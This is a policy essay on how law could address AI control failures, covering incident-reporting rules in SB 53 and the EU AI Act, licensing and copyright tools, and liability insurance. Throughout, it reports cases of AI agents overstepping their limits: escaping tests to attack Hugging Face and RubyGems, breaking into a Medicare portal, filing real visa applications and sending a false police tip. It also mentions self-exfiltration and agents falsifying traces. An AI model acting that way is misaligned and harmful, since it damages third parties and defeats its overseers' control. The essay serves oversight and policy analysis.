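Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
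- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

As LawAI explains, legislators wrote this definition of a serious incident for AI systems, not models. In the Act, a model is essentially a set of trained parameters, and a system is what someone builds with it for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The original proposal dealt only with systems. Legislators added duties for models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and reused the definition without adapting it.

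Property is the only item on the list that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack. In the context of AI systems, the word seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report. SB 53 avoids this doubt by including intangible property, but it requires $1 billion of damage.

The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines. Paragraph 103 adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is the attacker. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is clearer. Measure 9.3 requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a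 serious cybersecurity breach, and to submit the first report within five days.

Neither document binds a court. A developer could argue that the Commission cannot add a new kind of incident to a list that legislators wrote. LawAI replies that EU courts interpret a rule in light of its purpose, and that this rule exists to keep the AI Office informed about serious risks from models. That is persuasive, but a company deciding whether to report a break-in this week would prefer a clear text. (Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers models that a company only uses internally.)

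According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The European rule therefore led to a report and a response even though the legal basis was uncertain, while SB 53 apparently required nothing.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about its agents' attack on the RubyGems software library in May 2026. LawAI notes that the company also hasn't said whether it reported a break-in in Australia.

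In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering this, by emailing a general public inbox. It has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A law can address this delay by requiring a brief notice within days and a full report later. SB 53's short form would work for the early notice, but SB 53 does not require the full report.

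According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic's cases show how varied these incidents can be. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this to the government. The State Department had processed none of the applications and reported no breach of its systems. The episode was a control failure, but a law limited to cyberattacks would probably not cover it.

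Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery, whether 15 days or 72 hours, could not have prevented that. LawAI would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot avoid its duty to report by not looking for them.

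### The White House's demand

The visa applications led to the first action by the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In October, the Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and correct them. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

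The demand has no legal force of its own. A White House task force cannot create a reporting duty that courts will enforce unless a statute gives it that power, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

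On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much better definition than the one in SB 53. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. No one outside the company has to be harmed. The definition covers the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. It excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause, so it would not cover the AI tool in the Binance theft.

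A separate discussion in November may be more relevant to Binance. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task force considered how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI. The victims would file these reports, and they often know about an attack before the model's developer does.

California could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal guidance document, but only if it decides that the document's reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and would break state law if it failed to meet them.

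### Changing what triggers a report

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending the definition of "critical safety incidents" to a range of loss-of-control incidents. LawAI responded with detailed amendments that would require a developer to report when someone accesses, alters or copies its unreleased weights without permission, when a model circumvents the developer's controls, when a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, or when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. The developer would have to report these events even if nobody was injured. Cal OES could add further categories by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

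These triggers are useful because engineers can observe them. Engineers can usually establish whether an agent reached the internet, but people could argue at length about whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk". An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May. Under LawAI's definition, OpenAI would have had to report this by about mid-June, roughly three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company might have argued that nobody had yet "discovered" an incident because the staff did not understand what they saw, so the law should start the reporting period when staff observe the event, even if they cannot yet explain it.

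OpenAI also wants California to widen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the escapes in May, the visa applications or the false police tip. The narrower wording would spare the state many trivial reports but leave out the early warnings that would have been most useful.

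California seems likely to change its law on incident reporting. On 18 November, Governor Newsom announced recommendations to expand reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting". In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the law.

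### Near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it. The American government then created a confidential system for reporting near misses and asked NASA to run it, because NASA does not regulate airlines.

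SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but not with another developer whose test environment has the same weakness, so that developer could miss the warning. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES send confidential alerts to developers at risk and publish anonymised findings. The AI Act already allows European regulators to share some information with American ones.

The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, would go further and require companies to publish their agents' transcripts, including the engineers' instructions. This would let many more people check a company's account of an incident. But the transcript of a successful attack may contain stolen passwords and instructions for repeating the attack. Sending a confidential alert first, and publishing the transcript only after everyone affected has fixed the weakness, would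 avoid most of that danger.

Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters. Suppose one escape in 200 harms an outsider. A regulator that receives reports only of harm will wait, on average, for 200 escapes before receiving one, whereas a regulator that also receives reports of near misses can start asking questions after the first escape. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and none of the publicly known cases seems to have clearly required a report under SB 53.

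Near misses are difficult to define exactly. The federal guidance describes a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. LawAI would require developers to report near misses, along with any other incident they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. Relying on the developer's opinion protects developers that make honest mistakes, but gives reluctant ones an easy excuse not to report. GovAI wants governments to experiment with protecting companies from sanctions if those companies report early and candidly.

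### Who should investigate

A company's report contains only what the company knows and chooses to write down. GovAI therefore wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which Hugging Face badly needed in July.

Under SB 53, Cal OES cannot order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. LawAI's proposal would let the agency compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish the findings. It would also require developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

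In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations. It does not write safety rules, certify aircraft or punish airlines. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's own regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration must respond to recommendations addressed to it but may reject them. The manufacturer's engineers usually help because they know the aircraft best, but the board leads the investigation and can demand evidence.

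OpenAI cooperated with METR and Redwood Research in a similar way, but the agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, which an air crash investigator would regard as central. A separate body could also examine the government's mistakes. If a regulator had licensed OpenAI's test and missed the flaw through which the agents escaped, it would have a reason not to dwell on that in its own report.

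Aviation's model won't fit AI perfectly. A crash is hard to hide, while an AI incident may leave traces only on the developer's servers, where agents can falsify them. There may also be far more AI incidents than crashes. A new investigation board would probably have to choose a few serious cases to investigate each year and leave the rest to the companies.

### The cost of reading the reports

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than the government can examine. Suppose a developer's agents perform ten million tasks a day and circumvent a control once in a million tasks. That makes ten incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. If a specialist needs two days to examine each incident, the government would need about 33 full-time specialists for this company alone. If the agents circumvent controls once in 10,000 tasks, the government would need more than 3,300.

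Rules can reduce the reporting burden by letting developers group events with the same cause, so that the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would count as one incident. Developers could list minor events monthly and report escapes to the internet immediately. The word "significant" in the federal definition also helps, though companies and officials will argue about what it means.

Too little attention to incident reports would be a worse problem than too much paperwork. OpenAI's own staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and an official who received a "short and plain" description of the same alert would probably not have stopped the test either. Even a California official who understood the danger could not have used SB 53 to demand more information or order a pause.

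LawAI is right that reports matter only if somebody responds to them. GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and regulators to check that they have fixed it. This would cost companies little, but the government would have to hire people who can tell whether the fix works.

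## Copyright, patents and licence terms

A legislature has to act before anyone can compel an AI developer to obtain a government licence, admit an auditor or report an incident. But intellectual property rights already exist, and private owners can enforce them in court. Copyright lets the author of a text, picture or program control who copies it. A patent lets an inventor control who makes, sells or uses an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. An owner who can refuse permission can also grant it on conditions, and some scholars think those conditions should include safety requirements.

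An owner can change its licence terms with the next release, whereas California needs a new statute to fix SB 53's definition of an incident. Copyright is also easier to enforce than negligence law in one respect, because the owner has to prove copying without permission but not carelessness. If the owner registered the work in time, an American court can award at least $750 for it without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The court can also order the infringer to stop copying.

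Licence conditions can also pass to later users of the technology. Programmers who give software away often use a copyleft licence, which lets anyone copy and change the program as long as they release their version on the same terms. In 2008 an American appeals court held that a company could infringe copyright by ignoring the conditions on a free program for controlling model railways. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Court of Milan ruling that breaching a software licence removes the permission retroactively, which turns past sales into infringement.

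### The CAITE proposal

In 2023 Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in *Science* that AI developers should use copyleft to enforce ethical rules. They named the scheme Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). In an Undark article for general readers, *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, Schmit and Wagner argue that ordinary legislation is too slow for AI and that voluntary guidelines carry no penalty.

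Suppose a university publishes a collection of medical images under a CAITE licence. Anyone may use the images for free, but must assess and disclose the risks of what they build and report any unfairness they discover. A start-up that trains a diagnostic model on the images must accept these conditions and attach them to its model. A software company that adapts the model for hospitals must then accept them too, although it has never dealt with the university.

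The university probably has neither the time nor the lawyers to pursue a company three steps away. So it and all the other developers in the scheme give their enforcement rights to a quasi-governmental body. Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good", after patent trolls, which are companies that buy patents to sue people who use them. If the hospital software company concealed a fault, the body could fine it. If the company didn't pay, it would lose its permission to use the model and the body could sue it for infringement. The body could also issue warnings and recalls, publish guidance, and reward companies that report themselves.

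Schmit and Wagner expect the scheme to grow because a company that stays out can't use any of the models and data in it. They leave open who would run the body and who would decide what counts as ethical.

The conditions could also require a developer to isolate its tests and to pause any test its staff do not understand. But the companies whose models are most likely to escape have the least need to join, because they train their own models and can do without a free dataset. Copyleft also has a gap for internal deployment. The GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence, lets a company modify a program and run it privately without having to share its changes. A safety licence that copied this rule would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

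A copyright licence matters only to someone who needs permission, and American law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use. If training a model on the university's images is fair use, the start-up can ignore the university's conditions unless it separately agreed to them in a contract. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a licence on open-source code should extend to any AI model trained on that code. This proposal faces the same problem. The paper adds that governments would still need separate rules against misuse of the models.

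### Behavioural-use licences

A behavioural-use licence lets people download and adapt an AI model but forbids using it for certain purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed such licences as a legally enforceable addition to ethical guidelines. The licence for BLOOM, a language model, forbids using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether somebody will commit a crime.

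These licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that the licences' share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen such a licence. A common reason was that they wanted to publish their work but worried about how people would use it, so the licences may have led to some releases that would not otherwise have happened.

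By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. They describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models. About 650,000 models had a licence by then, so 12.1% is roughly 78,000, up from 41,700 in January 2024. Most popular models come without such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

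There is little sign that anyone enforces the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". A program can scan code to identify the model in an application, but it cannot easily detect whether the application's owner is using it to spread lies.

Many users probably never learn that the restrictions exist. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Only 4.2% of the applications built on models with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence with behavioural restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped those restrictions. An earlier audit of a different sample, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), put the survival rate of AI-specific licences at 0.4%.

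Both figures describe labels, so an application that lost StarCoder's label may still do nothing that the licence forbids. But its next user sees a label that permits everything, so in practice the licence's conditions are no longer passed on.

The restrictions also suit misuse better than control failures, because they limit what people may do with a model. A ban on using the model for hacking might not cover the Australian user, who only wanted a place in a fitness class. The licence would need a different kind of condition, such as requiring anyone who runs the model as an agent to limit what it can access and keep a record of what it does.

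### Is there anything to license?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of these licences may be unenforceable because the developer may not hold copyright in the model's weights or outputs. American copyright protects works of human authorship. No person writes a model's weights, and a court could regard them as a purely functional procedure, which copyright does not cover. The model's outputs have no human author either. If copyright protects neither, people can copy the weights or outputs without the developer's permission, so the developer cannot use a copyright licence to impose conditions on them.

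Comparing engineers to photographers gives a developer only weak support for claiming copyright in a model's weights. Engineers choose the training data, design the model and adjust the training, much as a photographer chooses the subject, the light and the moment. But photographers can usually foresee roughly what picture they will get, while engineers cannot foresee any particular weight. Copyright does protect the program that engineers write to run the training, but someone who downloads only the weights doesn't copy that program.

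Even if copyright protects the weights, breaking a licence condition may not always infringe it. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that players who used a forbidden bot in the game World of Warcraft had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying. A ban on harassing people with a chatbot looks similar. The developer would then have a claim for breach of contract, and would probably have to prove how much money it lost because a user harassed a stranger.

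Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. Suppose a student accepts a developer's terms, downloads its model, and posts a copy on another site without the terms. A criminal who downloads that copy has made no agreement with the developer, so the developer has no contract claim against the criminal. The developer can sue the student, but the student may have no money.

Federal copyright law can override a valid contract. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against a company that had collected public posts in breach of X's terms, partly because X was trying to create a private copyright system. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on competing with the developer to be harder to enforce than restrictions on harmful uses.

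Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly broke developers' terms of use. As of 2025, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over those terms. Henderson and Lemley think this is because the legal claims are weak. Another possible reason is that losing a case would show everyone else that they could ignore the terms.

The courts have not settled the matter since. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, which supports Henderson and Lemley on outputs. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* still found no settled precedent on weights. The most important recent decision concerns training data. On 29 September 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database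 Westlaw, against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Westlaw. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court to reject a fair use defence for AI training.

People wrote Westlaw's summaries, so the ruling does not support a developer's claim to copyright in weights. But it could help CAITE, because a start-up that cannot rely on fair use needs a licence and must accept its conditions. How much it would help is uncertain, because the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and lawyers expect to test its reasoning in the pending suits.

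Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms because a legislature can distinguish good uses from bad ones, while a company may use its terms to keep out competitors and discourage honest research. A statute can also make weak licence terms enforceable. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to bind their licensees to keep the hidden labels that identify AI-made images, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. But relying on a statute gives up the main advantage that supporters claim for intellectual property, which is that it needs no new legislation.

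### The gene-editing precedent

Patents offer a better example of a private owner restricting how a technology is used. CRISPR is a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2016 the Broad Institute, an American research centre that holds important CRISPR patents, licensed the method to Monsanto for use in crops on three conditions. Monsanto could not use it to make plants with sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. It also could not create gene drives, which spread a trait through a whole wild population, or develop tobacco for smoking. Broad's licences for medical uses also exclude changing the DNA of human embryos.

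Broad could set these conditions without waiting for Congress. Monsanto had good reason to comply, because it needed the method, planned to invest heavily in it, and would have had trouble hiding a new crop that farmers bought and regulators examined. If it broke the conditions, it could lose its licence and be sued for infringement.

The conditions are much less useful against someone who does not want a licence. Broad's licence terms did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court sent him to prison for the crime of practising medicine illegally.

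Patents are especially useful for AI because they cover private use. A company that runs a patented training method on its own servers needs permission even if it never releases the model, so a patent licence could have applied to OpenAI's prototype. The patent owner could require licensees to test their models only in isolation and report every escape. Google, for instance, holds patents on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and could in theory have set such conditions.

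Those patents would be hard to use as a restraint now. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that an abstract idea does not become patentable merely because a computer carries it out, so rivals would challenge the patents' validity. They would also argue that the patents do not cover their newer designs, and they could suspect Google of using safety as an excuse to slow them down. Google would have trouble proving what method a competitor uses inside its data centre, a problem Broad does not have with a crop grown in a field.

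Two other Supreme Court decisions limit what a patent owner can do. Under the 2006 decision, a court will order an infringer to stop only if the owner shows that money would not be an adequate remedy. Companies that only collect royalties often fail this test. CAITE's enforcement body would resemble them, though it could argue that no payment makes up for a dangerous model. Under the 2017 decision, a company that sells a patented product cannot use patent law to control what the buyer does with it. An owner that wants its conditions to last therefore has to license a method, as Broad did, instead of selling a product.

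### Copyright suits as a brake

People who want AI development to slow down may put more hope in copyright owners, who have filed dozens of suits over training data. *At the boundary*, an introduction to a set of papers on law and AI, discusses the scholar Pamela Samuelson's work on copyright as the one area of law that could "bring generative AI to its knees". It adds that arranging licences for everything a model learns from would be prohibitively expensive.

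Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training its models on lawfully acquired books was fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection, which he ruled was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest payment so far, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports.

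The settlement covers about 482,000 works and pays roughly $3,000 for each, before legal fees. A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per work, for a total of about $360 million to more than $72 billion. The threat of a verdict near the top of that range was enough to make a leading developer pay, which makes copyright one of the most powerful means of putting financial pressure on AI companies.

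Copyright liability has little to do with safety. The ruling against Anthropic concerned how it had acquired and kept pirated books, although ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on them. In Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the plaintiffs' own lawyers rely on Anthropic's certification that it used none of the pirated copies in any released model. Anthropic could have avoided the claim by buying the books, without any change in how Claude behaved.

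A developer that trains a perfectly obedient model on pirated books would owe the authors money, but one that buys its books would not, even if its model breaks out of every test. The settlement neither licenses nor bans Anthropic's future training. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), authors also keep every claim based on what the models write. In a similar dispute, Meta defeated the claim that its training had harmed the market for the authors' books, and is now fighting a claim that it helped other people copy books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

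A costly lawsuit can still slow a company down, which might give safety researchers more time, but lawsuits do the most damage to companies that cannot afford them. Ross, which made a search engine for lawyers that few people would consider dangerous, closed its service in 2021, years before any court ruled on whether its training was lawful. It blamed the cost of litigation. Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars and continued to develop frontier models.

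In a 2024 paper summarised by PPC Land, Carys Craig of Osgoode Hall Law School warns that if developers need permission for all their training data, only the most powerful companies will be able to afford the best data. Craig considers copyright "neither apposite nor equipped" to govern the development of AI, and thinks lawmakers should deal with each harm through the law designed for it, such as privacy law for invasions of privacy. Craig also doubts that stronger rights would help struggling artists much, because large corporations have often gained the most from past expansions of copyright.

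### Orders to destroy models and data

Besides payment, the American copyright statute allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced" (quoted in Andrews, *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*). Legislators had printing plates and master tapes in mind. If a model can reproduce long passages of a book, an author could argue that the model itself is such an article.

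No court had to decide this in the Anthropic case. The company agreed to destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them, but its certification meant that no released model was at stake. The FTC has gone further under consumer protection law. It ordered the home camera maker Ring to delete recordings it had used without consent to train its algorithms, along with the work products derived from them unless deleting those was technically infeasible.

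Destroying a model stops it from misbehaving if no copies survive. But under copyright law a judge would order this because of where the training data came from, so the developer could buy the same books, train again and end up with an equally dangerous model. As with a recall, the developer's customers would suffer too. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, warns that a business could spend heavily on an AI product and be "left with nothing".

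Destroying a model can also make an accident harder to understand. METR and Redwood Research could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already made it inaccessible. A court that orders a developer to destroy a model after a control failure should therefore let investigators examine it first.

### Compared with negligence

Dennis Crouch, a law professor at the University of Missouri, argued in 2024 that intellectual property influences what companies choose to develop but is poorly suited to regulating AI directly. It lacks the means to deal with problems such as biased algorithms, and companies can use secrecy claims to resist oversight. The Hugging Face case supports this, because intellectual property tools would give different people claims against OpenAI, but most of those claims would not make its next test any less risky.

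| Claim | Who may sue | What counts as a breach | Remedy | Would the next test be safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim, if the law recognises its kind of loss | Lack of reasonable care | Compensation | Yes, if OpenAI expects damages to exceed the cost of precautions |
| Copyright in the code the agents took | The owner of the code | Copying without permission | Compensation and deletion of the copies | Hardly |
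| CAITE licence | The enforcement body | Breaking a condition of the licence | A fine or loss of permission | Only if OpenAI used licensed material and the conditions covered internal tests |
| Patent licence | The patent owner | Using the method outside the conditions | Royalties, sometimes an order to stop | Yes, if the conditions required isolation and OpenAI needed the method |

Hugging Face may have a copyright claim because OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories. If it owns the code, it would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI would answer that courts usually look for a deliberate act by the defendant behind the copying, and that its agents acted without its knowledge. The damages would probably be small anyway, since companies seldom register private code and OpenAI has made no known use of it. Most of Hugging Face's loss was the cost of rebuilding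 its servers, which did not result from the copying.

A contract might help more. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July as a customer, so it had presumably accepted the company's terms of service. If those terms forbid customers to break into the servers, Hugging Face could sue for breach without proving carelessness. It could also recover purely financial losses, which negligence law may not compensate. OpenAI would argue that the terms govern how its staff use their accounts, and that nobody wrote them with escaped agents in mind. A company that had no contract with OpenAI could not make this claim.

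Licence conditions would have achieved very little in the Binance theft. A software licence would not deter thieves willing to steal $6.3 billion. If Binance bought its AI tool, the supplier's licence might have required Binance to limit the tool's permissions. But only the supplier could have sued over a breach, because Binance's customers are not parties to that licence, and the supplier would have had little reason to sue Binance, its own customer, after a theft.

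The terms would more likely protect the supplier against claims by Binance. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 widely available AI tools and found that a substantial majority rule out negligence claims against the provider and strictly cap damages. They want legislators to make some of these clauses void and to penalise companies that keep using them. A large company such as Binance can negotiate better terms than an ordinary user, but developers have so far used their contracts much more to limit their own liability than to require anyone to operate AI safely. Licence terms can therefore weaken the negligence claims they are supposed to supplement, though not claims by people outside the contract.

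### Where the tools do help

Revoking access is the most useful power licence terms provide. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a dangerous user within minutes, whoever owns the copyright in the weights. Clear terms make it harder for that user to sue over the loss of service. In the Binance case, nine days passed between the thieves' use of the AI tool and the theft. A supplier that hosted the model and noticed the strange commands could have suspended the account in that time, although the thieves might have found another way in. The developer of an open-weight model can revoke the licence, but this will not stop existing copies from running.

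Licence conditions on a patented method can work when the method is hard to avoid, licensees are few and an outsider can tell whether they comply. A new technique for isolating AI agents might qualify. Its inventor could license it for free to any developer that reports escapes and lets an inspector check the installation. This would spread good practice among developers that want the technique, but careless companies would do without it, and the law would have to deal with them.

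Licence terms can also serve as evidence. If a supplier's terms warned customers never to let an agent access a payment system without human approval, a deployer that ignored the warning would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen the danger. A third party injured as a result could not sue for breach of the licence, but could use the warning to help prove negligence. Schmit and Wagner suggest in Undark that regulators could also consider compliance with a CAITE licence when deciding whom to pursue.

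## Can damages deter a harm larger than the company?

Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to run a test that has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company expects to pay only $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion). If a safeguard that removed the whole risk cost $60 million, the company would lose money by buying it, even though it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Damages only partly deter such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

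Some developers are worth far more than $50 billion, but their market value overstates what they could pay in damages. It is mostly investors' guess at future profits, which would collapse after a catastrophe. A developer can also put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

People who agree about the danger still disagree about whether liability can solve this problem. Defenders of liability think that insurance can cover what the company can't pay, or that punitive damages for near misses can collect some of that money before a larger harm occurs. Defenders of prior regulation answer that the largest harms are the main reason to have rules, and that damages deter those harms least. A regulator's fines are also limited by what the company owns, but a regulator can stop a test before it hurts anyone.

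The harm from the Hugging Face attack is well below the limit of what OpenAI could pay for. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September, but it could certainly afford to.

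### How compulsory insurance would work

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that AI developers should have to insure against the harm they do to others, as car owners must in nearly every American state. Its reason is that an insurer that has to pay claims wants an accurate measure of the risk. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

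Suppose the law required the $50 billion company to carry $200 billion of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be 0.1% of that, or $200 million. If a $60 million safeguard would halve the risk, the insured company would buy it to save $100 million in premiums. Without insurance, the company would not buy it, because the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by only $25 million.

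Insurance also turns a remote risk into a yearly premium. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that this matters because the developers that get ahead are probably those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer that thinks a developer is too optimistic can charge it a higher premium.

The insurer could also make cover conditional on particular precautions and send engineers to check them. In OpenAI's case, a useful condition would have been to pause any test in which agents had reached the internet without permission. Staff saw this happen in late May, and the company might have taken it more seriously if continuing the test had meant losing its cover.

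This assumes that the insurer can see the safeguard and estimate how often accidents happen and how much they cost. If it cannot see the safeguard, the premium stays at $200 million and the company saves nothing by being careful. Allen's examples of losses from AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so their average is a poor guide to the next claim.

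Losses are also harder to insure when they arrive together. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year and their accidents are independent, their insurer can expect about 100 claims and will very rarely see more than 130, so it can manage with reserves of perhaps $150 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and one defect would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but the second insurer needs far larger reserves, and without them it is judgment-proof too.

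### What insurers did in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered some AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent, which means hardly anyone has priced it.

Insurers are now removing cover for harm involving generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

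By 31 July insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A year earlier there had been none. These figures count filings, not customers. AIG filed for an exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to use it. State commissioners have approved more than 80% of the requests, Allen reports. The Insurance Services Office was also drafting an exclusion for AI agents in July, before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

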